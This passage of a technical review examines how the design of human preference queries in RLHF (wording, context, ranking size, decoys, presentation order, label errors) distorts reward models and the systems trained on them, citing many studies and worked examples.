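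Another 42 justifications (23%) described the response that the participant had rejected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response, which confused Lucifer with a planet, as "specific and accurate". Justifications like this are the strongest evidence for constructed reasons, but they don't show that the person would choose differently if asked again, because people can find something to say for either of two similar answers. The remaining 71 (39%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either response.

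Participants' trust in the page may also have kept the count of detected swaps low. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown wasn't the one they had selected. A paid participant who noticed a mismatch might assume they had misclicked, or not want to cause trouble. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

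Wu argues that it makes no difference to RLHF whether people fail to notice a swap or fail to report it, because the training data is wrong either way. That would be true if the platform recorded the wrong response. In normal annotation, however, the platform stores the choice before anyone could swap it, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. It does suggest that asking annotators to confirm or explain a choice is a poor way to catch misclicks. In the kidney study, participants were asked to confirm each decision and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

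A missed swap could still affect later judgements. Wu cites a 2014 experiment with faces in which false feedback about people's choices affected their later choices, as we would expect if people partly learn what they like from what they believe they chose. Wu's own experiment can't show whether this happens with AI responses, because annotators weren't asked to judge the same pairs again.

### Changing the question and the training

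In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose between pairs of short clips from a simple game. In the game, a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. If one clip shows the vehicle collecting coins while going the wrong way, and the other shows it heading straight for the destination without arriving, the first has more points but the second shows better decisions.

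Some RLHF methods assume that people compare the points earned in each clip, which researchers call the partial return. Others assume that people compare regret, meaning how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. In one study, researchers trained ten people to use each rule and left another ten untrained. Each person then judged 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of training moved people's choices significantly towards the rule they had learned.

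The researchers then had people learn a rule in this game and apply it in a different one, with a spaceship and a new scoring system. Training on partial return still changed people's choices, but training on regret had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect cognitive overload, because participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second game. People in the regret group also reported more trouble staying focused and following the rule. However, untrained people's choices were already close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

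Changing only the question had smaller effects. Nine or ten people answered each version. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly, but statistically significantly, towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to think about expected points, but the question moved choices significantly towards regret. These tests treat judgements as independent even though each person gave many, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

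The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what people valued. This is plausible in their experiment because everyone learned the same scoring system beforehand. A person can know what a coin is worth and still answer differently when asked which outcome is better and which decision is better. But nobody gives annotators a true score for AI responses. If "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer would you rather receive?" produce different choices, a developer can't easily tell whether the wording changed the annotators' preference or the two questions measure different preferences.

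### How much of the conversation to show

The surrounding text can change a judgement by changing what the annotator knows. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers judge replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations. The workers saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. They judged whether each reply was relevant to the user's request and, separately, how useful it was.

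Workers who saw no earlier conversation gave more positive ratings. They had less evidence against a reply. For example, they couldn't see that the user had asked for a different kind of film. Seeing all the earlier conversation raised agreement on relevance from 0.53 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. For usefulness, agreement was 0.64 with no context, 0.68 with some and 0.56 with all. Workers judging usefulness also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with the earlier conversation, as when the system recommended a film the user had already seen but the user then said they would watch it.

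Usefulness labels from workers who saw no context matched those from workers who saw full context only 14.6% of the time. With three possible labels, random answers would usually match about a third of the time, so if the figure is right, the extra context must have shifted the ratings in a consistent direction. Different people worked in each condition, so some of the mismatches reflect differences between workers rather than the effect of context.

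These results don't show that workers invented their preferences, because a worker with a settled preference about recommendations can still rate a reply differently when they know more about the request. In practice, a reward model may learn to favour a bad reply because the worker who rated it lacked the context to see its faults. Siro and colleagues found that when the only added context was the user's initial request, which a simple program extracted, workers' agreement was 0.75 on relevance and 0.71 on usefulness, both higher than with the full conversation. They acknowledge that the label workers agreed on may not always have been the most accurate.

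On-screen tools are harder to assess because developers often change the task at the same time. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators first chose the best of five summaries, then switched to ranking as many of the best ones as they wanted, with a new tool for highlighting words. Agreement on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests unfamiliarity was part of the problem. All six said the highlighting was useful, including one who had never used it. The researchers suspect annotators felt pressure to praise their employer's tool, and similar pressure could discourage people from reporting a swapped response.

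### What a better query should aim for

If annotators have settled preferences, a better query gets answers closer to those preferences. Developers can reduce the reading load, balance the presentation order and collect more answers to average out random error. Asking the same person twice also makes sense. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using annotators' agreement with themselves to assess their work and set their pay. Its analysis suggests that this can work better than checking against an expert, especially where people are nearly evenly split, because agreement with an expert is then weak evidence that an annotator was careful.

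Scoring annotators on self-agreement can reward the wrong behaviour, though. An honest annotator who prefers A 75% of the time will give the same answer on only 62.5% of repeats, while someone who always picks the longer response will do so every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that an annotator can consistently interpret "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else.

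If annotators form their preferences as they answer, there may be no neutral query to aim for. Developers then have to decide which conditions should shape the judgement. They could copy ordinary use, where somebody reads one answer quickly on a phone, or give annotators the time and sources to reach a judgement they would stand by. An answer that states a mistake confidently might win in a quick reading but lose when annotators can check it. Developers would also need to record the wording, instructions and context with each label, because labels collected in different ways might not measure the same preference.

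Whether annotators hold settled preferences rarely matters for pairs with an obvious winner. For close pairs, developers who believe in settled preferences would collect more labels in the same format, which does reduce random error. But if the format helps create the preference, more labels will only measure the format's influence more precisely. Developers would then learn more by asking the same people again with different wording or a different layout.

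## How do these distortions reach the reward model and the trained system?

An error in annotators' answers can shrink, persist or grow as the developer splits rankings into pairs, fits the reward model, and trains the system to score well on it. Random mistakes mostly weaken the signal, but an error that consistently favours one kind of answer can survive the first two steps and grow in the last. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical analysis, simulated annotators and labels that researchers deliberately corrupted.

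### Splitting a ranking into pairs

One mistake in a ranking can reverse several of the pairs taken from it. If an annotator misreads the third-best of nine answers and puts it last, that mistake reverses six of the 36 pairs. If six different people had each judged one of those pairs, all six would have had to misread the answer to produce the same result.

The pairs therefore carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and the nine answers are evenly matched, the 36 pairs carry about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. A developer who treats the pairs as independent will report margins of error that should be about 1.8 times as wide. For a ranking of four, the six pairs are equivalent to about 3.6 independent comparisons, and the margins should be 1.3 times as wide.

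Dependence also caused the overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues explain that each answer in a ranking of K answers appears in K − 1 pairs, so when they shuffled the pairs, the network could adjust to the same answer up to eight times in one pass through the data. When they kept a ranking's pairs in a single training step, the network processed each answer only once, which also saved computation. Their formula averages the loss over a ranking's pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four.

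Splitting a ranking into pairs loses some precision compared with fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods approach the true scores as data grows if annotators follow Plackett–Luce, but that the scores from split pairs vary more. The loss is small when the answers are evenly matched. A ranking of nine such answers gives about as much precision as 12 separate pairs when fitted whole, and 11 when split.

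*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) shows that a developer can extract pairs that are independent under Plackett–Luce by using each answer in only one pair. Nine answers then yield just four pairs, which wastes most of the annotator's work.

Incomplete rankings can make scores wrong in ways that even unlimited data won't correct. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that this can happen when a developer extracts every available pair from a partial ranking and weights the pairs equally. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also distinguishes partial from complete rankings, and finds that simply splitting complete rankings into pairs works about as well as the joint method.

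The best-and-worst query produces this kind of partial ranking. Suppose answer A has a true score of 1, three other answers have a score of 0, and β = 1. Marking the best and worst of the four gives an annotator's preference for five of the six pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs puts A ahead by about 1.08 instead of 1, however many queries the developer collects. The missing pair is always the two middle answers. When A is one of them, it beats the other less often than usual, so leaving out these comparisons inflates A's lead. Khetan and Oh's rule for avoiding the error would keep only the three pairs that include the best answer.

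An error of 8% would matter little in practice, but these results all assume that the other answers shown don't influence the annotator. When they do, the error can be much larger.

### Similar answers and the choice of the best

According to *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), current training methods can reward the less popular answer when a query shows more than two answers. In the paper's example, 60% of people prefer one style of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about differences within a style. If a query contains one answer in each style, people choose the popular style 60% of the time. If it contains two answers in the popular style and one in the other, people choose each of the two 30% of the time and the third 40% of the time.

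A reward model that assumes IIA, when fitted to those shares, gives the less popular style a lead of ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such feedback into pairs might give more robust results, but warn that this could have its own flaws. Whether the conversion helps depends on what the annotator recorded. The table assumes that annotators who rank all three answers put the two similar ones next to each other, in random order.

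| What annotators record | How the developer fits it | Lead of the popular style |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two answers, one in each style | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| The best of three | Plackett–Luce | −0.29 |
| The best of three | Split into winner–loser pairs, then Bradley–Terry | −0.29 |
| A full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |
| A full ranking of three | Split into all pairs, then Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |

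Splitting a full ranking into pairs corrects the distortion caused by similar answers, but splitting a single best-of-three choice does not. Someone who picks one of the two similar answers probably also prefers the other to the third, but a best-of-three query doesn't record that. InstructGPT's method of splitting full rankings is therefore less precise than fitting them whole if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, but more reliable if some answers are near-copies.

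Xu and colleagues tested the argument on a neural reward model with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to look for a concise answer in 30% of queries and to try to learn more in the other 70%. The researchers built 800 training queries with one answer from each model, and another 800 with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

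The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they compared pairs or sets of four. Each set of four contained three GPT-4 answers, so each of these was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs after training on pairs, but less than half the time after training on sets of four.

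The problem gets worse as a system learns to produce the popular style more often, because more answers then split the votes of annotators who prefer that style. If 80% of the sampled answers are in the popular style, Xu and colleagues' formula implies that a reward model trained on best-of-four choices will favour the other style unless at least 66% of annotators prefer the popular one. The threshold is 77% for best-of-nine choices and 50% for pairs. In their simulations with more than two answers per query, systems trained with a reward model or with DPO ended up consistently producing the less popular style.

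This is close to a worst case. Real answers in the same style differ in accuracy and clarity, so annotators are rarely indifferent between them, and a clearly better answer would not lose half its votes to a similar one. The Oppenheimer test shows that a real network can learn the wrong order from such data, but it used one prompt and simulated choices, so it can't show how often this happens with human annotators.

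Pairwise queries don't protect every training method. Inclusive learning, a method meant to reproduce the spread of people's preferences, uses the system's own probability of writing an answer as that answer's score. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be worded in 100 ways. Their formula gives the first idea only a 13% chance of appearing. They expect this to favour long answers, because a longer message can usually be worded in more ways.

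### A decoy and any amount of data

The attraction effect can also distort the scores. In an invented example, annotators choose A and B equally often when shown only those two. When a decoy D, an inferior version of A, is added, 60% choose A, 35% choose B and 5% choose D.

If half of the queries include D, A wins 55% of all queries (the average of 50% and 60%) and B wins 42.5%. A model that assumes IIA places A relative to B using only the ratio of these totals. It therefore gives A a lead of ln(0.55/0.425), or about 0.26, whereas the queries without D would give a lead of 0.

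| Queries that include D | A wins | B wins | Fitted lead of A | Predicted win rate of A in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 51% | 48.5% | 0.05 | 51% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 46.3% | 0.13 | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 42.5% | 0.26 | 56% |
| All | 60% | 35% | 0.54 | 63% |

The fitted lead depends on how often the developer included D, which is unrelated to how much people like A or B. More data of the same kind doesn't correct this. When half of the queries include D, the lead is 0.26 with either 1,000 or 100,000 queries, and only the margin of error shrinks, from about 0.13 to about 0.01.

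Splitting each three-way choice into winner–loser pairs doesn't solve this problem either, since it gives a fitted lead of 0.27. A full ranking would preserve the order of the similar answers, but also the decoy's influence, because the annotator put A above B more often when D was on the screen.

The error can still average out across a whole dataset. If decoys are equally strong and resemble A in half of the affected queries and B in the other half, their effects cancel and the lead returns to 0. Reward models also learn from many prompts at once, so if decoys help long answers on some prompts and short ones on others, the model has no consistent pattern to learn. But if the system that writes the answers often produces a good long answer together with a flawed version of it, the decoys will mostly help long answers, and the reward model can learn to score long answers higher. It will then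 do so even on prompts that never had a decoy.

### Context that the reward model never receives

The presence of D is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions and the day of the week. The other answers in the query, their positions and the annotator's earlier queries are also hidden context, unless the developer gives them to the reward model.

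Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data orders the answers by their Borda count. This is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers:

BC(A) = average of P(A over X), taken over every other answer X

The name comes from a voting method in which a candidate earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below them. In outline, the proof is that when the model fits the data as well as it can, it predicts the number of wins each answer actually had. So if every pair of answers is compared equally often, the answer with more wins must have the higher score.

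An answer can win more comparisons overall than another answer and still lose to it directly. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, and the dataset also contains C, a copy of B with an added mistake. B beats C 95% of the time because the mistake is easy to see when the two are side by side. A beats C only 60% of the time because many people who like B's style still choose C.

A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 70%, so the fitted model scores B about 0.37 higher than A. Without C in the dataset, A would lead by 0.20. Every query in this example shows only two answers, so C cannot influence anyone's choice between A and B. A decoy can therefore distort the scores even when showing only pairs keeps it from distorting annotators' judgements.

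The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, annotators compare each answer with only a few others for the same prompt, so its score depends heavily on which ones. The theorem also assumes that presentation order makes no difference. Randomising the order mostly solves this problem because each pair then has one average win rate, but position bias still slightly shrinks the gaps between answers.

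Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores will still rank answers by their average value to people if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. Brief lapses of attention might meet this condition, but decoys and near-copies don't, because they help or harm particular answers. The researchers also prove that, in general, no method can recover the answers' average values from comparisons alone when the context is missing, even with unlimited data.

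One kind of hidden context, the criterion annotators used to choose between answers, has measurably affected reward models. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

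A developer who had only the combined model might not realise that its scores mix answers to two different questions. The two halves of HH-RLHF also contain different kinds of conversation, so the question isn't the only cause of the difference. And asking two questions was deliberate, whereas decoy and position effects are unintended.

### What random label errors do to the scores

After the choice-blindness experiment, Wu deliberately corrupted HH-RLHF's labels. Wu created versions of the 160,800 training pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one based on DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and the other on Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion.

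The reward margin is the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers in the test data. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score, changed much less. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped labels, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, so a developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

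The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose A is truly ahead of B by 1, so that it wins 73% of the time. If 10% of the labels are swapped, the win rate falls to 68% and the fitted lead to 0.78. A lead of 3 falls much further, to 1.83. Accuracy only measures which answer is ahead, and A stays ahead in both cases. With enough data, it would stay ahead until half the labels were wrong.

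A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the developer could multiply the scores to restore them. Changes in which response scores higher are more serious, and Wu found some of those too. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's preference was the reverse of the clean-label model's in 11% of test pairs. This rose to 20% with 30% swapped and 44% with 50% swapped. Retraining on clean labels from a different random start would probably reverse some pairs too, so the swaps may not have caused all of the 11%.

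The position and decoy effects would mostly change fewer labels than were needed to halve the margin. If recency caused the whole difference between first and second answers in HelpSteer2-Preference, it would change about 3% of choices between evenly matched answers. The decoy in the worked example takes 15% of choices away from B, but only in queries that include it. However, these errors are systematic, so a decoy can create a lead for an answer that had none, while random swaps shrink a good answer's lead.

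Errors that come from the query also fall mainly on close pairs. A position bias of 0.5 raises the favoured answer's win rate from 50% to 62% if the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% if it already leads by 3. Wu's targeted swaps suggest that errors on close pairs do the most harm. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed both reward models' ability to separate good answers from bad ones, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The swaps on close pairs reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% for the swaps on clear pairs.

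This test exaggerates the errors annotators would make. Wu reversed the labels on all the closest pairs, but somebody who guesses will still match the original label about half the time. An annotator with a position bias favours one side of the screen, which will sometimes have the right answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about where errors matter than about how much damage real annotators cause.

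Damaged labels may also make reward models rely more on shortcuts such as answer length. Wu reports that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50%, it fell to 0.15, but another measure of correlation, based only on the order of the scores, reached 0.39. When half the labels are swapped, they contain no information, so the remaining preference for length must come from the network or the training procedure rather than from the annotators.

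### Training a system on the scores

In the last step, the developer looks for answers with high scores, and this can turn a small error into a large change in behaviour. Under the usual method, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained system would satisfy

share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the system starts by giving A and B equally often, and the decoy has given A a false lead of 0.26. With λ = 1, the trained system gives A 56% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it gives A 93% of the time, and with λ = 0.05 more than 99%. People like the two answers equally, but the system has almost stopped giving one of them. If people slightly preferred B, the same false lead could make the system nearly always give the answer that fewer people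 want.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Wu used it to test the damaged reward models on 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. Selecting with the clean model raised the clean model's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% selection worked effectively no better than picking an answer at random.

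We would expect the zero at 50%, since a reward model can't learn people's preferences from labels that carry no information about them. More worryingly, every damaged model, including the one selecting at random, gave its selected answers higher scores as N increased. A developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was working.

The scores rise because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. Suppose the reward model's errors vary as much from one answer to the next as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution. The best-scoring of four answers will then score about 1.5 units above average but be only 0.7 units better in true quality. With 64 answers, these figures rise to about 3.3 and 1.7. Searching through more answers therefore finds a better one, but also widens the gap between its score and its true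 quality.

A trained system can fall short even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases where a system trained to choose the highest-scoring answer stays, on average, at least 0.1 reward units below the best possible system, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because a few lucky results can give a high score to an answer that seldom appears in the data. They propose lowering the scores of answers with little data behind them, and see the penalty in InstructGPT's training as one form of this caution.

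The penalty limits how far any error can push the system, but it also limits real improvement, because it applies no matter how much of a high score comes from a decoy or an answer's position. Lowering the scores of rarely compared answers wouldn't correct these errors either, because an answer that often benefits from a decoy may have been compared many times.

Wu's best-of-N test has other limits. The swaps were artificial, and Wu estimates that HH-RLHF's original labels already contained 10 to 15% errors. Wu compared the corrupted reward models with the uncorrupted one, which had learned from those imperfect labels, so the test measured how far the models diverged, not whether people would like the selected answers less. Wu also didn't train a system with reinforcement learning, in which repeated updates could make the errors larger. The reward models were small, whereas production models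 often have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and Gemma's results suggest that larger models may tolerate more errors.

### From annotators to a trained system

No published study appears to have collected people's judgements of AI answers while varying the query size, the other answers shown or the presentation order, and then trained a system on each set of labels. Separate experiments provide some evidence for each step from distorted judgements to the trained system.

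*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested how the help given to annotators affects the reward model, by having the same annotators label three similar samples of preference data with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also had a description of the task, the qualities to look for and labelling guidelines, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and advanced language models, the gain rose to 3.2 points.

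What annotators see and use can therefore measurably affect the reward model. But the extra help gave them new information, while a decoy or a different order changes their answers without adding any about the two responses. Part of the largest gain may also have come from the language models' judgement rather than better human judgement.

Eickhoff's experiment on search results is still the closest case with a measured distortion. In it, a search model trained on labels from decoy queries ranked web pages worse than one trained on labels from a plain task, which shows that a distortion in people's answers can reach a trained model. But the model learned directly from relevance labels, and nobody trained a second system against its scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether the error would have grown in that step.

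## Which query designs reduce the distortions?

Developers can prevent some of these errors when they design queries. They choose how many responses to show, which ones to show together, in what order, which answers to allow, how long people work, and how often to repeat a query. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from robot videos, medical images and simulated annotators, because few experiments have tested them on long AI responses.

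### How many responses to show

Small queries limit both cognitive overload and contextual bias, but they require people to read each prompt more often to make the same number of comparisons. The results for photographs and words support showing three to five items. For long responses, a pair is a safer starting point until the developer has measured how fast errors grow with query size.

The size doesn't have to stay fixed. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, describe a questionnaire that chooses the number and combination of options after each answer. It looks for the question with the highest value of

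expected information × probability that the respondent answers

Suppose people answer 95% of questions with two options, 90% with four and 60% with eight. If the options are evenly matched and β = 1, the Fisher information from picking a favourite is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Multiplying by the response rates gives an expected information per question of 0.475, 0.675 and 0.525, so four options would be best.

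Fukuda and Inoue tested their method only in numerical simulations, and their formula for people's choices assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Paid annotators also rarely leave a query blank, so the response rate wouldn't show that they had started answering carelessly. For annotation, it would make more sense to measure how consistent the answers are at each query size.

### Interfaces for comparing groups

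A better interface might let people handle more items than a plain list does. CLRVis, a tool from 2022, displays images of a system's behaviour on a scatter plot and lets the user compare two groups of them. It then records a preference for every pair across the groups, so one judgement between two groups of eight produces 64 preferences. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody had evaluated this method with real users.

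Their own tool arranges short videos of a simulated robot in a circular tree, with similar behaviours on the same branch. The user clicks branches to load two groups, removes any videos that don't fit, and chooses the group closer to the desired behaviour. Coloured lines show past comparisons and grey lines show suggested ones. The tool hides the reward model's scores so they won't influence the user.

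When the researchers recorded every pair across the groups, training often got stuck on poor behaviour. They then sampled only as many pairs as there were videos in the larger group, so two groups of eight give eight preferences. Sampling fewer pairs also limits the damage from a mistaken judgement.

Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work tried the group tool and an ordinary pairwise interface for 21 minutes each, in counterbalanced order. They had to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group tool, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots trained with the group tool scored higher on average (1,043 against 648), but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. One participant called the group tool "more cognitively demanding".

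The 86.7% figure is for recorded pairs, not decisions. If a typical group comparison produced four pairs, people made fewer than half as many decisions with the group tool. The lower error rate is plausible because random misjudgements of individual videos partly cancel out across a group.

In simulations with the same number of preferences for each method, group comparisons chosen by an algorithm led to worse results than pairs. Simulated users who chose their own groups did better than those who judged pairs, but the difference was not significant. They had an unrealistic advantage because they chose their groups using the true average scores.

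These results don't overturn the advice to keep queries small for long text. People can watch several short videos side by side, but two groups of eight 300-word responses would take 20 minutes to read. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend their tool for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and for trained, attentive users, and they doubt it would scale to language models. They also didn't test whether people judged two videos differently when other videos were in the group. For text, this kind of overview may be more useful for choosing two responses, which the annotator then reads without the rest of the group.

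### Which responses to show together

Near-copies split votes, and flawed copies can act as decoys, so developers can reduce contextual bias by screening for both. Software can find near-copies by comparing their wording, but a response that differs from another only by a factual mistake is much harder to find. Choosing at random which responses appear together also helps, because a response then doesn't always appear beside the same decoy. Some bias can still remain on average if one response has more flawed copies than another.

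Developers can also use a model to choose the next query. The simplest rule is to pick the pair whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. However, the model may be uncertain because it lacks data, or because the responses are so close that annotators can't decide either. A better measure subtracts the second kind of uncertainty:

information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if we knew the annotator's preferences

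Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that response A wins in each of two pairs. In the first pair, annotators choose at random, so their answers give no information about their preferences. In the second, annotators choose one response 90% of the time, but the model gives A and B equal chances of being that response. An answer then gives about 0.53 bits of information.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, select pairs with this measure. Their model assumes that people answer unreliably when items are nearly identical or too different to have any common ground for comparison. The method therefore favours moderately different pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues instead train three reward models and suggest comparisons on which the models disagree. Disagreement is more likely to come from missing data than from the items being close, since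 models with plenty of data on a close pair should all give each item about a 50% chance of being preferred.

Choosing only the hardest pairs can make each judgement less informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information about the gap between two responses' scores is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins and β measures how consistently annotators choose the higher-scoring one. With β = 1, an evenly matched pair gives 0.25 and a pair with a gap of 1 gives 0.20. But if annotators find the even pair so difficult that β falls to 0.5, it gives only 0.06. Position effects also change more answers on close pairs, so selecting them can add systematic error as well as noise.

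Choosing only easy pairs has the opposite problem. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives an example from a dataset scored by a language model, in which the prompt asks for the reply "OK". One response says "OK" and scores 10, while the other offers to help and scores 2. Most reward models would probably learn little from another pair like that.

*SPEAR* (2026) measured the trade-off on simulated robot tasks. Robots trained on randomly chosen pairs succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for those trained on the pairs that were easiest to distinguish. Choosing easy pairs avoided abstentions, but progress levelled off because the pairs didn't provide enough new information. The labeller was a program that imitated vision-language models, so the result doesn't show how much selecting pairs this way would help human labellers.

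*CLARIFY* (2025) provides some evidence from human experiments. Its method learns to represent clips so that hard-to-distinguish ones lie close together, then favours pairs that are far apart. People could distinguish the selected pairs more clearly.

For larger queries, *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, by Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, presents a method for choosing which K items to show from a larger collection. It uses D-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to reduce the overall uncertainty in the estimated scores. But it assumes the Plackett–Luce model, in which the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on the other items shown, so a set that looks efficient under this assumption could still contain a decoy.

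Any selection rule also changes which responses are compared, which can change their fitted scores. If developers reserve some of the budget for randomly chosen pairs, they can check whether the selected queries have skewed the results.

### Sorting a large set with pairs

A sorting algorithm can rank a large set without showing annotators more than two items at once. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested this on 50 brain scans in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*. Two technicians judged which scan in each pair was more distorted by the patient moving. In one condition, they compared all 1,225 pairs. In another, an algorithm used their earlier answers to choose the next pair and stopped when it had a full ranking, after 206 comparisons for one technician and 211 for the other.

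The more experienced technician spent 3.17 seconds on each comparison when sorting and 1.23 seconds when comparing every pair. So sorting reduced the number of comparisons by about 83% but the total time by only about 58%, from 25.10 minutes to 10.63 minutes.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the technicians hurried because they knew they had 1,225 comparisons to make. Sorting may also have required harder comparisons, since the algorithm must eventually put similar scans in order. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, counting queries would exaggerate how much time sorting saves.

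The two technicians' rankings agreed with each other slightly better when they were produced by sorting (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than by comparing every pair (0.71). This is encouraging, but it comes from only two people, and agreement doesn't prove that the rankings were right. Comparing every pair includes each scan in 49 comparisons, so the others can help offset a mistake in one. A sorting algorithm usually accepts each answer without checking it, so one mistake can put a scan in the wrong part of the list.

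Sorting also saves a smaller share of comparisons when there are fewer items. Jang and colleagues needed 310 comparisons to sort 70 scans, instead of the 2,415 needed to compare every pair, and 105 instead of 435 to sort 30. For nine responses to one prompt, the most efficient sorting method needs up to 19 comparisons instead of 36, and for four responses it needs up to five instead of six. The software should randomise which item appears on the left, because otherwise it may always show the item being placed on the same side.

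### Controlling the order

Counterbalancing the order of responses stops position effects from consistently favouring one source, and it takes almost no extra work. With two responses, a developer can simply swap them. Four responses have 24 possible orders and six have 720, but a developer needs only a few of them. With four responses, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each response in each position once. Each response also comes immediately after every other response exactly once, which balances the influence of the preceding response. Six responses need only six such orders.

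Each annotator needs a separately randomised query order, so that sequence effects can average out. Showing several pairs from one prompt together saves reading time, but a fully random order spreads them out and loses most of that saving. A compromise is to keep each prompt's pairs together but randomise the order of the prompts and of the pairs within each prompt. The first pair can still influence the next, but which pair comes first will vary between annotators.

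### Which answers to allow

A tie option lets annotators say they see no difference, so they don't have to choose by position or some other shortcut. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, and the other 40 see no difference but always choose the second response if they have to pick one. A gets 60 votes when it comes first and 100 when it comes second. If those 40 can choose a tie instead, the result is 60 votes for A and 40 ties in either order.

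But allowing ties also gives raters an easy way to avoid difficult comparisons, which is why HelpSteer2-Preference left the option out. A tie also omits any slight preference that a forced choice might have recorded. Jang's team let the technicians answer "no difference" in both pairwise methods, so their results don't show whether the option improved accuracy.

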